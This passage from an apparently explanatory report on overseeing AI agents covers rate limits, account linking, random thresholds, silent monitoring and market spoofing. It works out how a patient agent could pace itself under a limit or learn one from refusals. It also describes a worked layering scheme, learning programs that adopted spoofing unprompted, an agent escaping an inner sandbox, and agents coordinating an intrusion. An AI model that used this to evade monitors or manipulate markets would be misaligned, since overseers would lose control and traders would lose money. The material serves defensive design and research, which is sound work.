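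Such clues may not last. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) reports that another security vendor, Thales, found that bots now vary their technical traits and the timing of their actions. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which includes interviews with 14 experts about detecting AI systems outside human control, rates an agent's typical choices of websites, wording and cloud provider as moderately useful evidence. It rates activity at an inhuman pace as less useful because it is easy to mimic.

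Instances of the same model tend to write and solve problems more alike than different people do, even when they work for customers who have never met. Grouping instances by style may therefore link thousands of honest customers to one another.

### Linking honest users by mistake

Cequence (2026) describes a case in which shared traits were misleading. One platform received a flood of login requests from thousands of network addresses, all sent directly to the address its mobile app uses and without a normal visitor's browsing session. The requests came from a free software library that let AI assistants and home automation systems log in for their owners, and the tools that used it served hundreds of thousands of people. The traffic burdened the platform, but treating everyone with these traits as one attacker would have locked out legitimate customers.

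Wrong links also become more common as a service grows, because the number of account pairs rises with the square of the number of accounts. Suppose a test wrongly links one pair in 500,000. With 10,000 accounts, there are about 50 million pairs and 100 wrong links, which affect at most 2% of accounts. With a million accounts, there are about 500 billion pairs and a million wrong links.

Wrong links do more damage if the service follows chains of links, so that linking A to B and B to C puts all three in one group. If the errors are random, about 80% of the million accounts would end up in a single group, and a shared allowance for that group would run out almost immediately. If the service required two independent traits for each link, such errors would be much rarer, but it would also miss more accounts that do belong together.

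Errors in linking instances are rarely random. Students on a campus network, colleagues with the same company card and people who use the same privacy service share traits for ordinary reasons, so they are more likely than others to lose access because of something someone else did.

### Reliable identity and its price

Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs information or control beyond the record of requests. They suggest more reliable identity, a cost for creating new identities, and control over how people use the answers.

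The name a program gives itself is poor evidence of its identity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that 63% of the visits Cequence saw under the names of Perplexity's AI agents were attempts to find secrets, but any bot can claim such a name. Fastly therefore checks whether a visitor's network address belongs to the company it claims to come from. Some AI bots also add a cryptographic signature to their requests, which an impostor can't produce without the company's secret key. Both methods identify the company behind an agent, but not which of its customers is directing the agent.

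A cost for each new account weighs most on people who open many. If opening one costs $20 in fees and effort, an honest customer pays once, but someone who wants to divide a task among 1,000 accounts needs $20,000. That might stop a petty criminal but would hardly stop a government. Someone who steals accounts avoids the cost altogether, and the service may then blame the accounts' owners. Brown and colleagues suggest in the 2025 study that AI companies could also rely on the identity checks that banks already have to make, and point out that switching between accounts may itself create patterns.

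Controlling where the answers are used can work even when the service doesn't know who the user is. If an agent has to run its code in the service's sandbox, the pieces may have to be combined where the service can see them, and a gate can check the whole program before it runs. This doesn't help if the user can copy the code and run it elsewhere.

Stronger identity checks create problems for people who have done nothing wrong. Some have no passport or bank account. Others, such as a journalist's source or someone planning to leave a violent partner, may have good reason not to give their name. A database linking real names to everything people have asked an AI system would also be valuable to thieves, and governments might demand access to it.

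Linking accounts without names can also be intrusive, since the service has to compare what people write in accounts they may have kept separate on purpose. A buffer of suspicious requests is especially sensitive because it keeps a person's most alarming questions longest. Deleting those requests after a month would protect honest users, but it would also help an attacker who spreads requests over a longer period.

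Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues also mention, could avoid part of this conflict. In one possible design, an independent body checks a person's documents once and issues a digital credential. The service can then confirm that the holder has no other account there without learning who they are. But people could sell or lend their credentials, those without documents would still be excluded, and several people working together would still look unrelated.

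A service can also limit identity checks to the requests where they matter most. Cequence recommends extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. For a task divided into pieces, Sun and colleagues' formula suggests asking for identification at the piece that the fewest honest users need, because blocking one necessary piece stops the whole task. This inconveniences few people if honest users rarely need that piece, but if every piece is common, a check on any of them will inconvenience many.

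## What the agent knows about the limit

An agent can stay just below a threshold only if it knows roughly where the threshold lies. It will trigger the threshold if it guesses too high and do less than it could have if it guesses too low. Keeping a limit secret or unpredictable can therefore help overseers, but honest users need to know what they are allowed to do.

### How limits become known

Providers publish many of their limits, which customers need for planning. Someone who wants to process 5,000 records every night needs to know before signing up that a limit of 100 requests an hour would make the job take 50 hours. An agent's underlying model was probably trained on much of this documentation, including the default settings of common security products.

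An error message that explains why a request was refused saves an honest programmer from hunting for a fault that doesn't exist. If it also gives a time to try again, the program can wait instead of repeating the request and adding to the load. The message can do both without stating the limit, although the waiting time reveals something about the limit's time window.

An agent can also learn a gate's limit from its refusals, because each reply is feedback, as Sun and colleagues note. If the hundredth request passes and the next one fails, the agent knows the limit, and that knowledge stays accurate if the limit is fixed. Hiding refusals would be worse than revealing the limit, because a customer has to know that a payment did not go through.

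Instances can also learn about a limit from one another. Many agents keep notes so that a new session can continue where the last one ended, and if one instance records a limit, others that read the note can avoid triggering it. This makes an honest fleet more efficient, but a harmful fleet may have to trigger a fixed limit only once to learn where it is.

Companies also tell employees about limits, because employees need to know what could get their accounts suspended. Manuals explain the limits, and support staff answer questions about them. An agent working inside the company may be able to read the same manuals, and perhaps the alarms' configuration files.

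Most of these disclosures help honest users because gates interrupt their work. Knowing a detector's exact setting helps them much less. An organisation can therefore publish its rate limits and keep its alarm settings where its agents can't read them.

### What spammers gain from knowing the filter

Knowing how a spam filter works can make it much easier to evade. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled filtering as a game in which each side knows the other's incentives. They used emails from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. A standard filter that classified emails by their words missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter added up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, designed to anticipate this response, missed only 93 and blocked no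 legitimate email.

The second filter had an advantage because the spammer had tailored the messages to the first one. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the same words kept alternating from round to round between making an email look innocent and making it look suspicious. The filter designed to account for manipulation still did better than the standard one in every round.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek argued that attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a filter, and studied how they could learn enough to defeat it. They found efficient ways to do this for linear filters, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold. A limit on a single count is the simplest filter of this kind, so secrecy alone is unlikely to protect it for long.

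### A limit that changes at random

Suppose a gate counts the agent's actions in each time window, and going over the limit once ends all of the agent's activity. The overseers could announce a fixed limit of 100. Or they could draw one limit uniformly at random between 50 and 150 and keep it secret, or draw a new one from the same range for every window.

Under the announced limit, an agent that takes 99 actions per window never triggers the gate. In 30 windows it takes 2,970.

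If the limit is fixed but secret, the agent has to risk exceeding it, but only in the first window, because a rate that passes there will pass in all the others. A constant rate of 75 actions per window gives the highest average, about 1,690 actions, with a 25% chance of failing in the first window and a 75% chance of completing 2,250 actions.

If the overseers redraw the limit for each window, the agent risks being caught in every one. At 60 actions per window, it would trip a tenth of the possible limits, so its chance of getting through 30 windows without being caught is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The table shows other rates, counting only the windows that the agent completes.

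| Actions per window | Chance of a breach in each window | Chance of surviving 30 windows | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% | 1,500 |
| 52 | 2% | 55% | 1,158 |
| 60 | 10% | 4% | 517 |
| 75 | 25% | 0.02% | 225 |
| 100 | 50% | almost 0% | 100 |

A patient agent therefore does best by taking 50 actions per window, for a total of 1,500, about half of what it could do under the announced limit. An agent that knew which window was its last could ignore the limit there because it would have nothing to lose. It would get an average of 100 actions through in that window instead of 50, which would raise its total to only 1,550.

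The random limit also affects honest users. Someone who needs 60 actions per window would never reach a fixed limit of 100, but would hit the random one in one window out of ten. If a single breach permanently locked users out, only 4% of honest users who need 60 actions would still have access after 30 windows. The overseers therefore have to find out quickly who caused a breach and restore honest accounts. Each such user would give them about three cases to review in 30 windows.

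An announced limit of 50 would also hold the agent to about 1,500 actions, but it would stop the user who needs 60 in every window. So the random limit protects about as well against a patient agent and stops this user a tenth as often.

The current randomly drawn limit has to stay secret. A server would reveal it by sending each client its remaining allowance, as Polli, Martinez and Miller's draft standard proposes.

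### When a breach costs the agent little

The agent stays at 50 because a breach would block it from acting in all later windows. If the gate instead blocks further actions only until the next window starts, the agent can run into the limit every time and get as many actions through as the draw allows. That averages 100 actions per window, or 3,000 in 30 windows, slightly more than under the announced limit.

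In the example, each action above 50 adds one percentage point to the chance of a breach. The first extra action is worth the risk if the agent would lose less from a breach than it gains from 100 actions. This may well be true of an agent that can easily replace a lost account, or that runs many instances and loses only the one that caused the breach. Overseers can increase the agent's loss by suspending or investigating every instance they can link to the breach.

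Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, worked out this trade-off more generally. In their model the attacker keeps the gains from an attack even after detection, but pays a fixed cost when it happens. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also pays for false alarms. They found that the defender should usually pick the threshold at random. Within the range of thresholds in use, the chance of picking a particular one is

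(extra gain from going up to that threshold) / (cost of detection to the attacker).

If every action is worth the same, the defender should choose the threshold at random, with equal chances for each value except at the ends of the range. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gains 1 from each action and loses 120 if detected, so each threshold inside the range has a 1/120 chance of being chosen. If the agent lost only 10, the chance would be 1/10, and the range could cover only about ten actions.

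When the attacker in this model gains far more from its actions than it loses by being detected, it always attacks at full strength, even though the defender always detects it. False alarms that do the defender a lot of harm also help the attacker, because the defender then sets higher thresholds. The model covers a single encounter and assumes that both sides know these gains and losses, which overseers of an AI agent can only guess. It is hard to say what an agent loses when somebody shuts it down, particularly if other copies can continue its work.

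### Announcing the odds

The agent in the example knew that the limit lay between 50 and 150 and still could not do much better than 50 per window. Research on inspection games explains why overseers can often reveal how they randomise. These games model arms control, tax audits and ticket checks, where an inspector can't check everything. Each side does best by acting partly at random, because the other side would break the rules between predictable inspections, and the inspector would check whenever violations were expected.

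*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives formulas for the outcome of games with a fixed number of inspections. Suppose an inspector can make 3 inspections in 30 days, and the other side can commit one violation a day. The inspector catches any violation committed on an inspection day, which ends the game but carries no further penalty. Someone who knew the dates in advance could commit 27 violations. Without that knowledge, if all sets of three dates are equally likely, the best strategy averages (30 − 3)/(3 + 1) = 6.75 violations.

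In another version, the inspector announces the odds and commits to them, for example with a roulette wheel that the other side can check. The other side gains nothing from this. It follows the rules as long as any inspections remain, then breaks them on every remaining day. An agent that can count inspections would therefore know when it is safe to misbehave. Overseers can avoid this by making a new draw in every window, with no fixed total of inspections that can run out.

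Random timing can also help show that accounts are linked. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of attempts to copy an AI model by collecting its answers, proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts during randomly chosen periods. If the work moves to other accounts at those times, the accounts probably belong together. However, a harmless team whose systems switched to backup accounts set off this test in 82% to 98% of cases. A test with twelve weekly periods also takes about three months.

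### Silent monitoring

Unlike a gate's refusals, a detector's findings can be kept from the agent. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends this for safety tests and calls it silent monitoring. Records of what the agent does, including its network traffic, flow to the monitor, but nothing flows back. The monitor asks the agent no questions, leaves its inputs and rewards alone, and keeps its notes where the agent can't read them. It reports its findings to the people who run the test.

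This is meant to keep the agent from adjusting its behaviour to what the monitor has noticed. Feedback doesn't always help the agent much, though. When Pramod and colleagues told a model where and why a monitor had flagged recorded transcripts, the model managed to rewrite only 5 of 40 to pass in one test and 2 of 40 in another.

An agent that isn't told about the findings also can't use them to correct itself, so a confused but harmless agent would keep repeating its mistake until a person intervened. This may be acceptable in a test. In Lu's example, an agent escapes from an inner sandbox but remains in a larger controlled environment, and the evaluators let it continue to see whether it finds another way out or recruits another agent. They have to stop it if it could affect real systems or people, or if they can no longer monitor it properly.

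In a live system, overseers would also need gates to limit the damage in the meantime. Lu warns that an agent may notice the monitoring anyway, so the controls have to work even then. An agent may also be mistaken about what a monitor or scorer measures, so overseers can't count on it to react predictably. Silent monitoring is so far only a design, and Lu reports no experiment showing how much it improves detection.

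Stopping the agent can also reveal the limit, because any instances still running may work out what triggered the stop. Overseers could wait before acting to make the cause less obvious, but the delay would give the agent more time to do harm.

### The case against secrecy

Secret rules also hurt people who are trying to follow them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a bank that doesn't reveal how it decides on loans. Applicants try to infer the rule from other people's results and adjust their applications to it. Even a small error can affect many of them, because those who adjust tend to end up close to the cutoff. Some qualified applicants then narrowly miss a cutoff they would have met if the bank had published its rule.

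The bank may also make more mistakes overall, an increase the researchers call the "price of opacity". It can be negative, meaning secrecy sometimes improves decisions, but they found that it can also be quite large. In their experiments with a large set of loan requests, secrecy especially harmed applicants with few social connections.

Rate limits have a similar problem. If the limit is 100 per window and an honest program runs at 101, it breaches the limit every time. These accidental breaches take up reviewers' time and make deliberate ones harder to notice.

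Keeping the limit secret also makes suspensions harder to appeal. A suspended user needs to know the reason to show that the count was wrong or the work was legitimate, but a full explanation reveals the limit. An independent reviewer could check the records against the limit without disclosing it, although the user would then have to trust the reviewer.

Secrets also tend not to last. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring system. In a simulation by Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender gained from adding a second measurement that the attacker didn't know about. Most of that gain disappeared once the attacker knew about the measurement and both sides had adapted.

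Overseers should therefore treat any benefit from secrecy as temporary. If the random limit's range leaked, however, an agent would learn only that 50 actions per window are safe. Overseers could publish that number as a guaranteed allowance so that honest users can plan around it.

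## Spoofing and layering in financial markets

Traders who want to manipulate a market can make each of their orders comply with its published rules. The harm comes from the way the orders fit together. In spoofing, a trader enters orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about how many people want to buy or sell. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices. (In money laundering, layering means something else: passing funds through many transactions to hide where they came from.)

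### Misleading other traders through the order book

An exchange's order book is its list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Each order gives a number of shares and the worst price its owner will accept. If a new order matches a waiting one, the exchange carries out the trade at once. Otherwise the new order stays in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. Traders can see how many shares the waiting orders would buy or sell at each price, but not who placed them.

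Suppose the order book for a share looks like this:

| Price | Shares people want to buy | Shares people want to sell |
|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | | 500 |
| $10.02 | | 400 |
| $10.01 | | 300 |
| $9.99 | 300 | |
| $9.98 | 400 | |
| $9.97 | 500 | |

A trader who owns 300 shares could sell them immediately at $9.99 each and receive $2,997. Layering could bring in more:

1. The trader enters three orders to buy 600 shares each, at $9.98, $9.97 and $9.96. None of them leads to a trade yet, because nobody is selling that cheaply. The book now shows buyers for 3,000 shares and sellers for only 1,200.
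2. Other traders, many of them computer programs, take the apparent demand as a sign that the price is about to rise. Some buy the shares on sale at $10.01, and others offer $10.01 for more.
3. The trader sells the 300 shares at $10.01 each and receives $3,003.
4. The trader cancels the three buy orders. The apparent demand disappears and the price falls back.

The trader has gained $6. Whoever bought the 300 shares at $10.01 could now get only $9.99 for them, a loss of $6. That is a small amount, but a program could repeat these steps hundreds of times a day.

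The false orders are risky for the trader too. If the price suddenly falls before the orders are cancelled, other people may accept them, and the trader could end up with 1,800 unwanted shares. A spoofer therefore has good reason to cancel them as soon as the real sale goes through.

### What a check on single orders misses

Suppose the trader's broker has a gate that refuses any order for more than 1,000 shares. It would stop a single false order for 1,800 shares but would accept three orders for 600, because it checks each one separately. If the broker instead applied the limit to the total of the trader's waiting buy orders, a simple form of pooling, the gate would accept only the first false order. The book would then show buyers for 1,800 shares and sellers for 1,200, which is a much weaker signal.

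A limit on the total doesn't distinguish false orders from honest ones, though. Market makers are firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices. They may keep large orders waiting, and they cancel and replace them whenever the price moves, so neither a large total nor frequent cancellation proves manipulation.

The sequence of a trader's actions is more informative than their number. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) gives the example of a trader who buys, enters three more buy orders below the market price, sells, and then cancels the three orders. This looks like spoofing. It would not look like spoofing if the trader instead entered a buy order, cancelled it, sold, entered two buy orders, bought, and cancelled the two orders. Both sequences contain one purchase, one sale, three new orders and three cancellations, so no threshold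 on the number of actions could distinguish them.

### How far the comparison with slow intrusions goes

In spoofing, as in the slow intrusions and divided tasks described in earlier sections, each action can pass its check even though the actions together cause harm. Spoofing is most like the false supplier case, where the harm also depends on how a few ordinary actions relate to one another.

Spoofing is a poor comparison for agents that act slowly, because it can be very fast. *Market Manipulation*, by Wang and Wellman, reproduces an example from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that took 0.6 seconds. The trader allegedly placed a series of large false sell orders, which pushed the price down until a real buy order went through. The trader then immediately replaced them with large false buy orders, which pushed the price up, and sold at a profit.

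A slow intruder benefits when a time window ends and the count restarts, but a spoofer doesn't need this. Everything that happened in those 0.6 seconds would fit in a one-minute window, so a longer window would not help unless the detector also linked the false orders to the trade on the other side. An alarm read five minutes later comes too late to prevent the trade.

Longer records do help detect repeat spoofers. Suppose honest traders cancel a large order on the other side of the market just after 10% of their trades, and spoofers do so after 60%. In Wald's sequential test, each trade followed by such a cancellation multiplies the likelihood ratio by 6, and each trade without one multiplies it by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Three such cancellations in a row bring the ratio to 216, past the limit of 99 in the earlier example.

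But the 10% is an average over all honest traders. A market maker that updates its orders on both sides after every trade would show the same pattern nearly every time, so the test would flag it sooner than the spoofer. Repetition is good evidence of a habit but weaker evidence of its purpose.

### A ban without a number

The United States banned spoofing in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a large reform of financial regulation. The statute describes spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". This definition doesn't specify an order size, a number of cancellations or a time limit. The ban applies to the markets that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates, mainly those for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.

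The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the regulator applies the ban on spoofing. A single instance is enough if it was intentional. Accidental, negligent and even reckless trading does not count, and traders may cancel an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. To judge intent, the regulator looks at the state of the market, the person's pattern of trading and how much of each order led to a trade. It may still treat a partly completed order as spoofing if the trader meant to cancel all of it.

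Industry groups objected that honest trading can look the same. A company hedging against a price change may order more than it needs, to be sure of getting enough, and then cancel the rest. One commenter asked to exempt any order that others could have accepted, however briefly. The final guidance doesn't include this exemption, which would have covered all three false orders in the example above, since anyone could have sold to the trader at those prices.

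The ban on spoofing depends on the trader's purpose, so a trader can't comply just by staying below a numerical threshold. The law against splitting cash deposits also depends on purpose, but the reporting rule it protects has a published threshold.

Surveillance software still needs numerical thresholds because it can detect orders but not intentions. It can flag suspicious cases for people to investigate, but a trader who knows the thresholds can try to stay below them. If investigators discover the conduct by other means, the trader can't use the lack of an alert as a defense.

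The definition is harder to apply to a program that discovers spoofing by itself. Byrd points out that the owner may not have intended to deceive anyone, so the conduct may not violate the ban as the regulator interprets it, even though other traders lose just as much money.

### The JPMorgan case

Schoenberg and Robinson (2020), in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case*, reported that JPMorgan Chase admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay more than $920 million, then the largest sanction for spoofing. The case involved 15 traders on two trading desks over eight years. The CFTC (2020) reported hundreds of thousands of spoof orders for futures on precious metals and US government debt, placed on three exchanges.

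If there were 200,000 false orders, they averaged about 100 per trading day, or roughly seven per trader if all 15 were active throughout. A busy trading desk could send that many extra orders without changing its daily totals much.

Markets Media's *JPMorgan pays record fine for spoofing and manipulation* dates the conduct from at least 2008 to 2016, so it began about 12 years before the settlement. Two traders in related cases had already settled with the regulator and signed formal cooperation agreements. When the law depends on intent, such witnesses can be valuable because they can explain why a trader placed an order, while the order record shows only when the trader entered and cancelled it.

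### Joining orders into one record

To recognise a sequence of actions, a detector needs data showing which orders came from the same trader. Byrd explains that public market data is aggregated and anonymous, so outsiders can't link any two orders to one person. Many researchers therefore study spoofing in simulated markets. Byrd also cites a Brazilian study that used a brokerage firm's private records, in which each trader had an anonymous but consistent code. This allowed rules designed by experts to identify probable spoofing.

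Surveillance staff need an audit trail for the whole market that lists every order, change, cancellation and trade, with the time and the account responsible. If the trader in the example used one account for the three false orders and another for the sale, the first account would show only orders that were never filled, and the second would show a single ordinary sale. Staff could see the pattern only by linking the two accounts.

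The trader could also use two exchanges, or place false orders in one product to move the price of a closely related one. An audit trail that covers several exchanges has to identify the same customer at each, which is difficult if the customer trades through different brokers. The exchanges' clocks also have to agree. If they differ by a second, the combined record may put the cancellations before the sale, and in a case that lasted 0.6 seconds the sequence that indicates spoofing would be lost.

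Operators of AI agents face the same problem when one instance prepares a change and another carries it out. A shared task label helps them link the instances, but they also need accurate timestamps to work out which actions led to others.

### Programs that learn to manipulate

Researchers have studied for more than a decade whether trading programs might learn to spoof. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) uses a small decision model of a trader who wants to increase an investment quickly in a rising market. The trader sometimes can't buy more because nobody is selling, but can spoof to attract sellers. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most situations. In one situation, spoofing let the trader reach the goal in two steps instead of four.

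To represent fines, the researchers then raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, and only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, because even when it worked only 10% of the time, it was still among the best choices in some situations.

In the model, the trader pays the fine for every manipulative action. If regulators detected only one action in a hundred, the fine would have to be about a hundred times as large to have the same average effect. JPMorgan paid roughly $1,000 to $4,600 per false order, depending on how many hundreds of thousands of false orders there were. That is far more than the $6 in the example, but actual gains per order may have been much larger, and traders who expect never to be caught may ignore the fine.

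In 2020, Wang and Wellman studied what happens when a manipulator and a detector adapt to each other. They trained a detector to distinguish a simulated spoofer from an honest market maker. They then trained another program to make the spoofer's orders look like the market maker's while changing them as little as possible. Finally, they retrained the detector on the altered orders. They ran this cycle three times.

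| Orders | Effect on the price, compared with the original | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 1 | – | 100% | 411 |
| First rewrite | 0.50 | under 1% | 100% | 362 |
| Second rewrite | 0.30 | 0% | 100% | 310 |
| Third rewrite | 0.22 | 0% | 100% | 303 |

Each rewrite almost completely evaded the existing detector, but the disguise made the false orders less effective. A trader who made the same real purchases and sales without any false orders earned 324 on average, so from the second rewrite on, spoofing was no more profitable than trading without it. By the third rewrite, the false orders moved the price only a little more than the honest market maker's orders, which scored 0.15 on the same scale.

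This detector limited the harm even when the manipulator evaded it, as did the industrial detectors that Urbina and colleagues compared. But the first rewrite kept half the effect and much of the profit, so the time it takes to retrain a detector matters. Wang and Wellman caution that a better disguise might preserve more of the effect than theirs did.

These spoofers followed a strategy that the researchers had written. Byrd instead asked whether a program trained only to make money would learn to spoof by itself. His simulated market contained 1,010 other traders. Ten of them were very fast and predicted prices from the order book, which made them vulnerable to false orders. The learning program could buy, sell, enter orders and cancel them, and its reward was its profit minus small transaction costs.

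Byrd first trained a recogniser on sequences of 20 actions from a spoofer he had programmed and from honest traders. It scores each sequence between 0 and 1, with a high score for one that looks like spoofing. In one experiment, he used it to steer the learning program away from actions that would raise the score.

| Trader | Average daily profit | Spoofing score | Average daily result of the order-book traders |
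|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest strategy | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that cannot cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing strategy | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner with all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with all actions, steered by the recogniser | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten order-book traders, which Byrd reports separately.

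The unrestricted learner adopted spoofing without being told to. Removing its ability to cancel orders prevented this completely, but honest traders also need to cancel orders. Byrd concludes that the steered learner made a good profit without spoofing.

There is reason to doubt this, because the steered learner earned about forty times as much as the honest traders, and the order-book traders still lost about fifty times as much to the market as they did alongside the fixed honest strategy. The learner may have found a legitimate strategy that the simpler programs missed, or a harmful one that the recogniser had not learned to detect. The recogniser's score can't be used to tell which, because Byrd defines spoofing here as a high score. He acknowledges that his method inhibits only the behaviour it recognises.

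### Gates and detectors in TradeGauntlet

Brokers have begun to let customers' AI agents place and cancel orders. In the preprint *TradeGauntlet*, four independent researchers (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how gates and detectors affect such agents. They built a simulator with one security and one account under test. Its order book normally has 10 lots (standard trading units) at each of three buy prices and three sell prices. They generated the market's random movements in advance to compare controls under the same conditions.

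The per-order gate rejects any order for more than 20 lots, which is twice the usual quantity at the best price. It also rejects orders at a third price on the same side and orders that would trade with the account's own waiting orders. The aggregate gate also caps the account's total waiting orders on each side at 20 lots.

Three of the detectors look for orders that the account cancelled soon after trading on the other side: a single very large order, orders at three or more prices, or several orders whose combined size is large. A fourth raises an alert when the account trades with itself.

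The researchers programmed a simple manipulator that entered six orders for 10 lots each at one price. All six passed the per-order gate, which would have rejected a single order for 60 lots. In 40 simulated markets, the detectors for large single orders and for orders at several prices never raised an alert. The detector that adds up order quantities raised an alert in every market.

With the aggregate gate in place, the detector raised no alerts. It could not have raised any, however the account behaved, because the gate allows at most twice the usual quantity and the detector fires only at three times the usual quantity. Overseers who see alerts stop after they install a gate should therefore check whether the detector can still fire. If it can't, the lack of alerts is no evidence that the agent has improved.

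Whether the cap also removes the manipulator's gain depends on how the market reacts to false orders, and the researchers had to make assumptions about this. In the simplest version, the price moves by two steps when the imbalance of the book exceeds 0.4:

imbalance = (quantity to buy − quantity to sell) / (quantity to buy + quantity to sell)

In the layering example above, the imbalance is (3,000 − 1,200)/4,200 = 0.43, so the price would rise by two cents, as in that example. Under the 20-lot cap, a manipulator can raise one side of the simulated book from 30 lots to 50, which makes the imbalance 20/80 = 0.25. That is too little to move the price, so the cap removes the entire gain. If the price reacted at an imbalance of 0.2 instead, the cap would remove none of the gain.

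The researchers also used one day of trading in five Nasdaq stocks in 2012 to estimate a more gradual response. Those data show that an imbalance tends to precede a price change, but not how much one trader's false orders would move the price. In a separate simulator with over a thousand trading programs, a display of false orders six times as large as another moved the price no further. The cap's value in a real market is therefore unknown.

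### Language models with honest tasks

Nandi and colleagues then ran 1,680 sessions with two Anthropic language models, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session represented 12 minutes of trading, and the model made a decision every minute after seeing the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reasons for any refusals. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

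Neither model triggered an alert while buying. In market making, every alert came from a self-match, in which a new order traded with the model's own waiting order. The table compares sessions without a gate to sessions with the aggregate gate.

| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | none | 30 | 10 | 22.9 |
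| Sonnet, task only | aggregate | 30 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | none | 30 | 2 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | aggregate | 30 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | none | 120 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | aggregate | 120 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | none | 120 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | aggregate | 120 | 0 | 10.5 |

The gates removed the alerts by refusing any order that would have caused a self-match, but they also reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15% across both prompts. Of the 89 refusals, 63 were for trying to place orders at too many prices, and only 9 were due to the cap on total quantity. A broker that looked only at the total loss of trading might relax the quantity cap and gain very little. The limit on the number of prices is a sensible precaution against layering, but honest market makers often have orders at several prices too.

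With the reminder, Sonnet had fewer self-matches and no clear loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its trading by 2.8 lots per session without a detectable benefit. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

No session triggered a spoofing alert, which is reassuring, but the evidence is limited. The sessions were short, the tasks were legitimate, and both models came from one company. Between 7% and 8% of sessions were incomplete because a reply was unreadable. The researchers also checked these sessions only with their fixed rules, and an automated search found order patterns that those rules missed.

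### A better detector and its false alarms

Nandi and colleagues also trained a detector on seven measurements of manipulative and honest sessions, such as the share of displayed orders that the trader cancelled. It caught all 2,400 sessions in which they tested the patterns from the search. However, its training examples came from the same family of strategies, so a manipulator who traded in another way might escape detection.

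The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large honest market maker, but none of the 400 sessions by four other honest traders. Its overall false alarm rate was therefore 3%, below the 5% that the researchers had allowed in training, but a broker who looked only at that rate would miss that all the false alarms came from one busy trader. If one such market maker traded 250 sessions a year, staff would have to investigate about 38 false alarms a year.

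Adding a simpler detector made this worse. It compares the number of orders and cancellations with the number of completed trades, an idea the researchers took from European rules for exchanges. On its own, the simpler detector caught 76% of the 2,400 manipulative sessions. Together, the two detectors and the fixed rules caught no more manipulative sessions than the trained detector alone, but they flagged the market maker in 23 of 100 sessions.

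Some false alarms depended on small differences in timing. The fixed rules exclude orders kept open for more than 180 seconds. A market maker that renewed its orders every 170 seconds triggered an alert in 39 of 40 sessions, while one that renewed them every 190 seconds never did, although both were trading for the same legitimate purpose.

Gates also reduced market makers' trading. One version refuses new orders from an account that has cancelled more than 90% of its orders over the last 30 minutes. Together with the aggregate cap, it reduced the large market maker's trading by 14% in 12-minute sessions, but by 75% in one-hour sessions because the market maker kept regaining access and losing it again. A trial shorter than the gate's window can therefore greatly understate how much the gate reduces trading.

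These figures all come from a simulated market, and the researchers designed the strategies, controls and labels themselves. The researchers have no evidence on how well the detectors would work in a real market, where many accounts trade many securities on several exchanges.

They also asked Sonnet to act as the manipulator and design orders that would move the price without triggering an alert. It declined in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. They did not try other wordings or other models. A refusal also would not stop a person who designed the orders by hand or used an ordinary search program.

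## What AI agents have done and how fast overseers reacted

Real incidents can reveal agent behaviour that simulations miss, but three kinds of behaviour may leave similar logs. People can split a task among many instances, agents can start to coordinate without being told to, and an agent could decide by itself to keep its activity below a limit it knows about.

People have split tasks, for example in the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. Agents coordinated on their own in July 2026, when several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have published a clear case of an agent that chose to pace itself below a known limit. Bollinger and colleagues raise the possibility that agents could imitate human pacing. A successful case would be hard to find, since incident reports start with something that somebody noticed.

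### The intrusion at Hugging Face

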